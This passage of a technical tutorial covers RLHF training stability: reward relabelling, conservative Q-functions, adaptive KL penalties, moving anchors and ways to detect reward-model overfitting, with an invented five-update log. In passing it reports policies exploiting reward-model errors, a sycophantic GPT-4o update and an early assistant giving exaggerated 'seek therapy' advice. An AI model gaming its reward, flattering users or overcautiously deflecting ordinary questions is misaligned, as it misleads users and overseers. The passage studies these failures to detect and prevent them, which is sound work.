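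Neither method updates the network that predicts future reward, which must still learn from the new rewards. If a refit makes the reward model worse, relabelling also applies the new errors to the whole history at once, so thousands of old steps reinforce them.

PPO needs less relabelling because it discards each batch soon after generating it. In the language experiments, Ziegler and colleagues made four passes over each batch before moving to the next. A developer who stores language model outputs to train on later should rescore them after every reward update.

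### Overestimated values

Control algorithms often learn a *Q-function*, which predicts the total future reward from taking a given action in a given state. These predictions tend to be too high because the policy chooses actions with high estimates. If ten actions are all worth 0 and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will average about 1.5.

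An overestimate in one state then spreads to the states that lead to it, because the Q-function is trained to match the immediate reward plus the estimated value of the next state. When the reward comes from a model trained on few labels, errors in the reward add to errors in the Q-function.

*STAR* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) addressed both sources of error in simulated control. It trained the reward model with label smoothing, using labels of $1-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the best-fitting gap between two clips' total scores is about 2.9. The reward model already limited each step's score to between −1 and 1, but over 50-step clips the gap could still have reached 100 without smoothing.

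Their second remedy is a more conservative Q-function, trained only on actions that the policy has taken. It values a state using a soft maximum over the stored actions, which lies between their average value and their highest. For example, if the buffer holds two actions with estimated values of 1 and 3, a soft maximum of the form $\log\left(\tfrac12(e^1+e^3)\right)$ gives 2.4. If the ordinary Q-function estimates that an untried action is worth 8, that estimate has no effect because the buffer contains no example of the action.

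The cautious Q-function defines a reference policy that gives each action a probability proportional to $e^{Q}$, and a KL penalty keeps the trained policy close to it. The paper prints this penalty with a plus sign, which is probably a misprint, because maximising that objective would push the policy away from the reference. Bai and colleagues proved that, with a finite number of states and actions, the cautious values never exceed those from ordinary training. The two are equal once the data cover every action in every state.

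This protects the policy from wildly inaccurate value estimates for untried actions, but not from a reward model that assigns too high a reward to an action already in the buffer, because both Q-functions learn from that model's rewards.

#### Label budgets and results

The online experiments used few labels, which came from a simulated annotator that made no mistakes. The group allowed 100 comparisons each for a running robot (Cheetah Run), a button-pressing task and a window-opening task; 200 for a two-legged walker; 1,000 for a four-legged walker; and 4,000 for sweeping an object into a hole. Separate experiments on fixed recordings used 100 to 1,000 comparisons from real people.

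Across the six online tasks, the method averaged 94% of the performance of an algorithm trained on the true reward. The next best method, MRN, reached 70%, and PEBBLE reached 53%. The researchers then removed each remedy in turn.

| Version | Cheetah Run (return) | Opening a window (success) | Sweeping (success) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both remedies | 713.5 | 65.0% | 81.2% |
| Cautious Q-function only | 609.2 | 50.0% | 59.7% |
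| Label smoothing only | 579.7 | 41.2% | 51.4% |
| Neither | 491.5 | 10.0% | 41.6% |

Each remedy helped on its own, and the cautious Q-function helped more than the other remedy in all three tasks. On the window task, combining them gained less than the sum of their separate gains, which suggests that they partly fix the same failures, but on the sweeping task it gained more than the sum. The table reports averages without their spread, so small differences may be due to chance.

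On Cheetah Run, the group also compared the predicted values with the true discounted return. The full method overestimated the return by 7%, MRN by 25%, and SURF, a method that uses pseudo-labels, by 32%. These results support the group's explanation, but they cover one task and compare whole methods, so they don't show how much of the difference came from the cautious Q-function. The percentages also depend on how the learned reward's arbitrary scale is matched to the true reward's scale.

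Even a small amount of smoothing ($\varepsilon = 0.01$) gave a noticeable improvement, and the best value was larger for tasks with few labels than for tasks with many. Bai and colleagues take this difference as a sign that overfitting becomes less severe as labels accumulate. A developer could therefore reduce $\varepsilon$ during a run, though Bai and colleagues tested only fixed values.

These results don't transfer directly to language models trained with PPO, which doesn't use a Q-function to choose among untried actions. Its value network can still be wrong after the reward changes, and a KL penalty towards a reference model serves a similar purpose to the cautious reference policy.

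### Adjusting the KL penalty

A fixed $\beta$ doesn't keep the policy at a fixed distance from the reference model. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds could end at quite different KL divergences. For some experiments, they therefore set a target divergence and let a controller adjust $\beta$:

$$e_t = \operatorname{clip}\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\,e_t).$$

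If the policy has moved too far, $e_t$ is positive and the penalty grows. If it is too close, the penalty shrinks. The KL targets were 10 nats for cheerful fiction and 6 nats for vivid description, where a nat is the unit of KL divergence under the natural logarithm. In the summarization runs, $\beta$ stayed fixed, at 0.03 for Reddit posts and a higher value for news.

The clipping limits each change in $\beta$ to 2%. In the example where a refit doubled every score gap, $\beta$ must also double to restore the balance, which takes at least 35 adjustments. At one adjustment per batch of 1,024 episodes, this takes about 36,000 episodes, and the policy can overshoot its target during that time. Normalisation corrects the same problem before the next episode. The controller is more useful for slow changes that normalisation misses.

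A divergence target can also do harm when labels are few. If the reward model has learned almost nothing, its scores barely change the policy, so the divergence stays below the target and the controller keeps lowering the penalty coefficient $\beta$. The policy eventually reaches the target anyway, mostly by fitting noise. At the start of such a run, it would be safer to treat the target as an upper limit and never let $\beta$ fall below its initial value.

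### The moving-average anchor

Asghari and colleagues replaced the fixed reference model with an *anchor* that slowly follows the policy. If $\theta$ stands for the policy's weights and $\bar\theta$ for the anchor's, each update sets

$$\bar\theta_{t+1} = \eta\,\bar\theta_t + (1-\eta)\,\theta_{t+1},$$

where $\eta$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\eta = 0.99$, for example, the anchor closes half the distance to a stationary policy in about 69 updates. If the policy keeps moving at a steady pace, the anchor trails it by 99 updates' worth of movement. The penalty therefore limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it can eventually go. This suits a run in which new labels keep correcting the reward model, because the policy isn't tied for ever to its starting point.

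The penalty also measures the KL divergence from the anchor to the policy, the opposite of the direction that Ziegler and colleagues used. Suppose the anchor gives two words a probability of 50% each and the policy reduces one of them to 0.5%. The penalty is then 1.96 nats, compared with 0.66 in the other direction. This penalizes the policy more for abandoning a word that the anchor still uses, which should help to preserve variety.

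### The affirmative nudge

With the anchor alone, the policy improved for a while during online training, and then its performance collapsed. Asghari and colleagues say such collapses are common in earlier online methods.

Their original update rule, for a prompt $X$ and two outputs $Y$ and $Y'$, was

$$\Delta\theta = \left(p - \tfrac12\right)\nabla\ln\pi_\theta(Y|X) - \beta\sum_{\ell}\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_{\bar\theta}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\right)_\ell.$$

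Here $p$ is the reward model's predicted probability that $Y$ beats $Y'$, and the sum covers each token (a word or part of a word) in $Y$. An output that is likely to win becomes more probable, and one that is likely to lose becomes less probable. The new rule adds a small positive number $\epsilon$, which the group calls an *affirmative nudge*:

$$\Delta\theta = \left(p - \tfrac12 + \epsilon\right)\nabla\ln\pi_\theta(Y|X) - \beta\sum_{\ell}\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_{\bar\theta}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\right)_\ell.$$

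The software uses each pair in both orders. If the first output has a 69% chance of winning, the signals without the nudge are +0.19 for that output and −0.19 for the other, which add up to zero. With a nudge of 0.01 (an illustrative value, since the paper describes it only as small), they are +0.20 and −0.18. The policy still learns which output is better, but the nudge makes both outputs slightly more likely than they would be without it.

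With the nudge, the policy's performance no longer collapsed, and the group didn't have to lower the learning rate. They did not test why the nudge works.

One possible explanation is that the policy samples each token of a candidate from only the five most probable ones. Under this sampling, the average of $\nabla\ln\pi$ at each token equals the gradient of the log of the five tokens' total probability. The nudge therefore moves probability towards those five tokens and away from tokens that the policy never samples and nobody compares. Without the nudge, lowering the probability of losing outputs might gradually move probability to those unseen tokens until the text deteriorates. Measuring the probability outside the top five in runs with and without the nudge could test this.

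This update rule also makes training less sensitive to the size of the scores, because $p - \tfrac12$ always lies between −0.5 and 0.5. If a refit doubles a score gap from 0.8 to 1.6, the signal rises from 0.19 to 0.33, but doubling a gap from 6 to 12 barely changes it. Adding a constant to every score does not change the signal.

### Refitting the value network

Methods with a value network need another step after the reward model is refit, because the network still predicts the old reward. If a prompt's outputs now score higher, PPO makes nearly all of them more likely, even the bad ones, until the network learns to predict the new reward. Many implementations subtract the average advantage in each batch, which removes an error shared by all prompts but not differences in error between prompts.

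In control tasks, a small change in reward can cause a large change in value. If a refit adds 0.05 to the reward at every step, comparisons between clips of equal length stay the same, but with a discount factor of 0.99, as in the Atari experiments, the total discounted future reward rises by $0.05/(1-0.99) = 5$. Resetting the mean reward to zero avoids this shift.

For other changes, the developer can pause the policy while the value network adapts:

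1. Generate new outputs from the current policy and score them with the new reward model.
2. Train only the value network on these scores.
3. Resume policy training when the network's error on fresh outputs stops falling.

This needs computation but no labels. After Ackermann and colleagues fully reset the value network, it needed 20,000 outputs, which took about 34 minutes to generate and train on. A network that keeps its old weights may need fewer outputs, especially if normalisation has held the scale steady.

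Refitting the value network after every reward model update is a reasonable precaution, but it has no direct experimental support. The closest precedent is from Ibarz and colleagues, who trained on demonstrations in two rounds before their main training began. In the first round, of 20,000 batches, the untrained reward model gave small random rewards. The second round, of 60,000 batches, used the learned rewards so that the Q-function could adapt before the policy returned to the game. However, they did this only once, their Q-function also determined the policy's actions, and they did not compare the result with a run that skipped the second round.

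### Slower training and earlier checkpoints

A lower learning rate makes each policy update smaller. This leaves more time for new labels to arrive and for the value network to adapt, but the policy still moves in the same direction. When Asghari and colleagues lowered the learning rate without the nudge, the collapse came later and the policy performed worse than with the nudge.

Reverting to a checkpoint from before the collapse also gave a worse policy than the nudge did. Reverting recovers the earlier performance but gives up any further improvement. The policy will probably fail the same way again if training resumes with the same reward model and settings.

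Choosing a checkpoint can also require many annotations. In their offline version, the group saved the policy after every 160 batches and kept the checkpoint that did best on 1,000 test prompts. A run of 200,000 prompts in batches of 64 has about 20 checkpoints. The simulated annotator could compare them all for free, but human annotators would have to make about 20,000 judgments.

### When the reward model stays wrong

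A lower learning rate and a return to an earlier checkpoint only delay the failure if nobody corrects the reward model. The moving anchor also offers no lasting protection. To see why, suppose the policy reaches its optimum under a KL penalty, and the developer then makes that policy the new reference. With the same reward model, the next optimum is

$$\pi_2(y|x) \propto \pi_1(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta} \propto \rho(y|x)\,e^{2r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

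At $\beta = 0.1$, an output that scores half a point too high is overweighted by a factor of about 148 after the first stage and about 22,000 by the end of the second. A moving-average anchor also compounds the error, but over many small steps. With a fixed reference model, the factor never exceeds 148, which limits the damage, although that limit may still be too high.

The KL controller limits how far the policy moves from the reference model, but not in which direction. Within its limit of 10 nats, a policy can learn to copy the opening of every article as easily as it can learn to write better summaries. The nudge prevents one kind of collapse, but $p$ still comes from the reward model, so the policy continues to favour whatever that model overrates.

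Normalisation, relabelling and value refitting are useful, but they may help the policy exploit a bad reward model sooner because they make it better at following the scores. In the Atari runs with frozen reward models, policies exploited loopholes even though no outdated rewards or moving targets disrupted training.

Ibarz and colleagues point out that annotators can mark down an exploit as soon as it becomes common, so new labels on the current outputs address the cause. The stabilising methods are most useful for keeping the policy intact until those labels arrive. In a run with few annotations, it would therefore be safer to keep the reference model fixed between batches of labels and update it only after people have preferred the current policy's outputs to the reference model's.

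## Detecting overfitting during a run and holding back a bad update

A policy may not recover from training on a bad reward model, so the developer needs to spot a bad refit early, ideally before the policy trains on it. The policy's reward curve can't show whether a refit is bad. Several other measures can help, though each has a weakness.

| Measure | Human labels needed | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
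|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between training and held-out loss | A held-out set | Memorised labels | Errors on outputs unlike those in either set |
| Accuracy on old and fresh comparisons | A held-out set and labels on current outputs | Distribution shift | How much each error matters to the policy |
| Calibration | The same labels as for accuracy | Overconfidence | Errors outside the range of scores tested |
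| Disagreement between reward models | None | Outputs on which the labels give little guidance | Errors that all the models share |
| Change in scores at an update | None | A new scale or new rankings | Errors that the old and new models share |
| Human win rate against the initial policy | Comparisons between the two policies | Whether the policy has improved | Labelers' own mistakes, and the cause of a fall |

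### Loss, accuracy and calibration

A held-out loss far above the training loss is the usual sign of overfitting, but this gap may not show up in the logs after a single pass through the labels. Training software normally records the loss on each batch just before the model learns from it, so in a single pass every recorded loss comes from labels the model hasn't trained on yet. The developer has to recompute the loss on the training labels after the fit to see any memorisation.

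To detect distribution shift, the developer needs fresh comparisons between the current policy's outputs. Lower accuracy on these doesn't prove that the reward model has failed, because better outputs can be harder to rank. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) collected comparisons of chat replies from three sources: their original model, the best of several replies as picked by a reward model, and a series of policies trained by reinforcement learning. Their final reward model was trained on data from all three, yet its test accuracy was 74% on the first, 70% on the second and 67% on the third.

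Calibration helps to distinguish hard comparisons from a bad reward model. The average probability that the model assigns to its preferred outputs is its predicted accuracy. If predicted and measured accuracy are both 67%, accuracy is low because the comparisons are close. A model with a predicted accuracy of 80% and a measured accuracy of 67% is overconfident, and with 200 comparisons that difference is about four standard errors.

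Bai, Jones and colleagues found that reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons were very well calibrated, but the researchers trusted this result only within the range of scores they had tested. One reward model scored a fluent, inaccurate explanation of American elections much higher than an honest admission of ignorance. The researchers had written the inaccurate answer, so it was probably unlike anything in the training data.

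### Warning signs that need no new labels

At each refit, the developer can score a fixed set of outputs with the old and new reward models. The policy hasn't changed yet, so any difference comes from the reward model. The mean and standard deviation of the scores before normalisation are worth recording, as is the share of same-prompt pairs whose order has changed. If 30% of the pairs have switched order, the policy has a substantially different target. The switches may be corrections, so they are a reason to look at some of the pairs before deciding whether to use the new model.

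The spread of scores between outputs for the same prompt also matters. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a small spread slows policy training, however accurate the rankings are. The minimum time needed to gain a given amount of reward scales as the variance to the power $-1/3$, so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles it. In one experiment, a reward model that kept the true reward's ranking but had scores closer together improved the policy more slowly than models that ranked only about 60–66% of the policy's outputs correctly.

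Unusually high scores are another warning. Bai, Jones and colleagues found that the policy's harmlessness scores in an early version of their assistant had reached the top end of those in the labeled data. Many policies from that stage answered any remotely sensitive question with the same exaggerated advice, such as telling users who expressed displeasure to seek therapy. A developer can track how many current outputs score above, say, 99% of the labeled ones.

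*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) looks for outputs whose internal features in the reward model are unusual. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the centre of a group relative to the group's spread. The paper proposes using the resulting outlier probability to detect exploitation during training and stop early.

Disagreement between several reward models can serve a similar purpose. The developer puts the models' scores on a common scale, then checks whether their average disagreement is higher on the current policy's outputs than on the initial policy's. A rise suggests that labels on current outputs would be useful. Low disagreement is weaker evidence that they aren't needed, because the models may share an error. The experiments described earlier used ensembles to choose queries or calculate rewards, so they don't establish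 how much disagreement should stop a run.

### Validation comparisons that later become training labels

Ziegler and colleagues used mixed queries for validation during their online runs, each with two outputs from the initial policy and two from the current one. The win rate was the share of answers that picked an output from the current policy, and it would be 50% if the two policies were equally good.

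They collected these comparisons at a constant rate. In the earlier example with 60,000 labels, by contrast, only 6% of the labels collected after the start cover the last quarter of the run. If the validation rate is constant per episode, a quarter of the validation queries fall in that period, so the developer can still see a late decline.

The group used the answers only to evaluate the policy at the time, so it could then add them to the reward model's training data. Later reward training can't change how often people preferred that policy's outputs, so monitoring uses up few labels.

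An answer can't fairly test a reward model that has already trained on it, but the order of use can solve this problem:

1. Use the new answers to estimate the current policy's win rate.
2. Test the candidate reward model on them before it has trained on any of them.
3. Decide whether to use the candidate, then add the answers to the pool for the next refit.

The candidate is trained without the newest labels for one round, but every answer is still used. When the labeler picks a current output, the answer also shows that the labeler prefers it to the other current output. If the labeler picks a current output in 60% of queries, 200 queries give 120 such comparisons. These comparisons overrepresent prompts on which the current policy did well, so a separate sample of fresh comparisons is a better test of accuracy.

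The win rate is also a check on the scores. If the average score has risen by 2, the Bradley-Terry model predicts a win rate of roughly 88%. Bai, Jones and colleagues found that their reward model's predictions were too optimistic when people chatted with the policies, largely because the predictions were based on existing conversations written with other models. The win rate and the scores should therefore be measured on the same prompts.

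*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that training and evaluation failures will be correlated when both depend on human approval. Preference tests can mislead, as they did with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew. According to Lambert, in *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, offline benchmarks looked good and users in A/B tests preferred the new model. Expert testers felt that something was off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy. Having experts check a small set of outputs for known exploits can catch problems that the ordinary win rate misses.

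### Two reward models on separate halves of the data

Bai, Jones and colleagues also tested for overfitting by splitting their comparisons in half and training a separate reward model on each half. They trained the policy on scores from one, the *train model*, and used the other, the *test model*, only to score the same outputs. They repeated this with policies from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In every case, the two models' scores agreed early on, but the test model's score later fell below the train model's, which suggested that the policy was exploiting errors in the train model. Larger reward models were more robust to this.

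Before comparing the two models' scores, the group subtracted each model's average score on a held-out set of several thousand samples. With few labels, matching the standard deviations would also be sensible.

The test needs no extra labels, but each reward model gets only half of them. For helpfulness data, the group fitted accuracy with a formula containing the term $0.015\log D$, where $D$ is the number of comparisons. If the logarithm is natural, halving the data lowers accuracy by about 1 percentage point. This estimate comes from tens of thousands of comparisons and probably understates the loss for a small pool. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models were near chance below about 2,000 comparisons, so splitting 3,000 labels between two models could leave both near chance, even if one model trained on all 3,000 would be useful.

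A developer can use the two half-data models only for a short trial, then train a new reward model on all the labels and restart the policy from its checkpoint. This takes more computation, but the final run makes full use of the labels.

As with an ensemble, the two reward models' scores can also agree when both are wrong. If labelers reward copied sentences, both models will probably learn to reward them too. Bai, Jones and colleagues called their results inconclusive for this reason.

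A simple calculation shows how much the test can miss. Suppose that over the initial policy's outputs, the true reward has a variance of 0.6, the error shared by both models 0.3, and each model's own error 0.1. If all these parts are independent and normally distributed, the optimal policy at $\beta = 0.5$ changes the average scores as follows:

$$\text{train: } \frac{0.6+0.3+0.1}{0.5}=2.0, \qquad \text{test: } \frac{0.6+0.3}{0.5}=1.8, \qquad \text{true: } \frac{0.6}{0.5}=1.2.$$

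The gap in the test is 0.2, but the train model overestimates the improvement by 0.8. Because the gap can be so much smaller than the error, a narrow gap is only mildly reassuring, though a widening one is still a good reason to stop.

Average scores can hide problems among the highest-scoring outputs. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* compared the full distributions of learned and true rewards using the maximum mean discrepancy. The averages moved closer together over successive rounds, but in every round the distributions diverged again once the policy had moved far from its starting point. A real run has no true reward to compare with, but the developer can compare the distributions of the train and test models' scores instead.

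### How well accuracy predicts policy quality

How useful an accuracy test is depends partly on how the policy will use the reward model. In *best-of-n sampling*, the policy generates several outputs and the software keeps the one the reward model scores highest. *RewardBench 2* tested 113 reward models this way and found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark accuracy and performance on other tasks.

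With PPO, the benchmark helped identify the weakest of 17 reward models, but all those scoring between about 50 and 68 produced similarly good policies. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different base models, or when their training prompts differed. Developers can avoid both mismatches by building the reward model from the policy's starting model and training it on the same prompts.

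*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) trained ten reward models on data with different shares of reversed labels and treated each in turn as the true standard for the other nine. The rank correlation between accuracy and policy performance was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy led to quite different policies. For the same annotation budget, testing more outputs per prompt predicted policy performance better.

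In another experiment, the test outputs came from the model that was about to be trained. For PPO, the correlation was 0.65, compared with 0.61 for the original benchmark, but for best-of-n sampling it was lower than the benchmark's. Because these outputs came from the model before policy training, the experiment didn't test whether fresh comparisons can detect distribution shift later in a run.

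Razin and colleagues give more direct evidence for testing a reward model on the policy's own outputs. Reward models that did well on an existing dataset but poorly on the initial policy's outputs trained the policy poorly and tended to cause overoptimisation. Accuracy alone didn't predict the early gain in true reward, but a combination of accuracy and score variance correlated with it at 0.94. That figure comes from only a handful of reward models, including the one with artificially compressed scores.

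Work from 2026 also finds that a reward model's accuracy is a limited guide to policy performance. In *R-Align* (2026), the accuracy of generative reward models correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38 with policy performance across three benchmarks. On one of these, all the models scored between 73% and 76%, which left little variation to predict from. A measure that also checked the models' reasoning reached a correlation of 0.95 on that benchmark, but it can't be used on an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, which produces no reasoning. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) points out that some wrong rankings don't harm policy training. Accounting for the harm of each error usually improved the predictions, though some correlations remained weak. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its test of individual users' preferences predicts policy quality better than other benchmarks do, for both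 best-of-n sampling and PPO.

Accuracy is therefore more useful for rejecting a reward model that performs near chance than for choosing between two decent ones. Small samples make that choice harder. Suppose an old and a new reward model judge the same 200 comparisons and disagree on 50, and the new one is right on 30 of those 50. The new model leads by 5 percentage points, but the standard error of the lead is 3.5 points.

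### Telling the failures apart

| Held-out comparisons from the training source | Fresh comparisons | Policy after the update | Likely cause | First response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor, though the model fits its training labels well | Usually poor | Learns little or gets worse | Overfitting | Train for fewer passes, regularise more or add labels |
| Good | Poor | Gradually gets worse | Distribution shift | Label current outputs |
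| Good | Good | Suddenly gets worse | Reward scale or value network | Restore the checkpoint, then check both |

If the reward model fits even its training labels badly, it may need more training, or the labels may be too inconsistent. Sending some queries to several labelers, as Ziegler and colleagues did, shows how much of the poor fit comes from labelers disagreeing with each other.

Bai, Jones and colleagues add to the evidence that labels on newer outputs help with distribution shift. They trained two policies with the same settings and about 44,000 comparisons each. One used only comparisons from the original model, and the other used an equal mixture of comparisons from their three sources. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

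The diagnosis in the last row is an inference from how policy training works. A change of scale or an outdated value network can harm the policy without affecting the reward model's accuracy. To tell which is responsible, the developer can restore the checkpoint, normalise the scores and repeat a short trial. If the policy still gets worse, the developer can check the value network's error on fresh outputs next. None of the experiments described here tested this procedure.

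### A worked log of five updates

The following log is invented. The developer permanently keeps 200 comparisons out of training as the old-source test. Once the policy has started training, the developer also tests each refit on 200 fresh comparisons between current outputs. Each win rate comes from 200 validation queries. After each decision, the developer adds the fresh comparisons and validation answers to the pool.

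The developer follows this rule:

1. **Delay** the update if accuracy on either test is not more than two standard errors above 50%. The policy pauses while people label more outputs.
2. Otherwise, train the policy on the new scores for a trial of 50,000 episodes.
3. **Reverse** the update if the win rate against the initial policy falls by more than two standard errors of the difference. This restores the earlier policy, value network and reward model.
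4. **Accept** the update if the win rate passes this check.

In Ackermann and colleagues' experiment, the value network needed 20,000 outputs to recover. The trial is longer than that, so a brief disturbance is less likely to trigger a reversal. In the table, the number after each ± sign is one standard error.

| Labels in the pool | Old-source accuracy | Fresh accuracy | Win rate before the trial | Win rate after the trial | Decision |
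|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 56% ± 3.5 | – | – | – | Delay |
| 1,000 | 64% ± 3.4 | – | 50% by definition | 57% ± 3.5 | Accept |
| 2,000 | 67% ± 3.3 | 52% ± 3.5 | – | – | Delay |
| 3,500 | 68% ± 3.3 | 64% ± 3.4 | 61% ± 3.4 | 47% ± 3.5 | Reverse |
| 5,000 | 70% ± 3.2 | 66% ± 3.3 | 61% ± 3.4 | 66% ± 3.3 | Accept |

**At 500 labels, the developer delays the update.** The two-standard-error range for the reward model's accuracy is 49–63%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. The model's loss is 0.35 on the training labels but 0.78 on the held-out ones, worse than the 0.69 it would get by scoring both responses in each pair equally. This suggests overfitting, so the developer collects more labels and makes fewer training passes at the next refit.

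With 1,000 labels, the update passes. The range is now 57–71%, which excludes chance. The policy hasn't trained yet, so there is no separate fresh test. After the trial, the policy's win rate is 7 points above 50%, or two standard errors, and the rule only requires that it hasn't fallen significantly.

**At 2,000 labels, the decision is to delay.** Accuracy is good on the old source, but the range for fresh outputs is 45–59%. The two accuracies differ by 15 points, with a standard error of 4.9. The reward model's confidence implies 74% accuracy on the fresh comparisons, so difficult comparisons alone can't explain the result. The likely cause is distribution shift. Returning to the previous reward model wouldn't help, because it was trained on even fewer labels from the current policy. Policy training therefore pauses while people label the policy's outputs.

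**At 3,500 labels, the developer reverses the update.** The confidence intervals for both accuracies exclude chance, so the trial begins. The win rate then falls by 14 points, almost three times its standard error of 4.9. On a fixed set of outputs, the standard deviation of the scores has risen from 1.0 to 1.9 because the software skipped normalisation after the refit. The developer restores the checkpoint and fixes the error. The policy stays paused while people label another 1,500 comparisons.

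**With 5,000 labels, the developer accepts the update.** Both accuracies are above chance, and this time the developer normalises the scores and refits the value network before the trial. The win rate rises by 5 points, with a standard error of 4.8. The update passes because there is no sign of harm, but the evidence that it improved the policy is weak.

With so few queries, the rule will miss many small declines. If the true win rate fell from 61% to 56%, the test would detect the decline only about 16% of the time. Detecting it half the time would take about 775 queries for each win rate. Comparing the new policy directly with the checkpoint is more sensitive and takes half as many labels as measuring both against the initial policy. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the same decline would give the new policy a 45% win rate against the checkpoint, and a test with 200 queries would detect that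 about 29% of the time.
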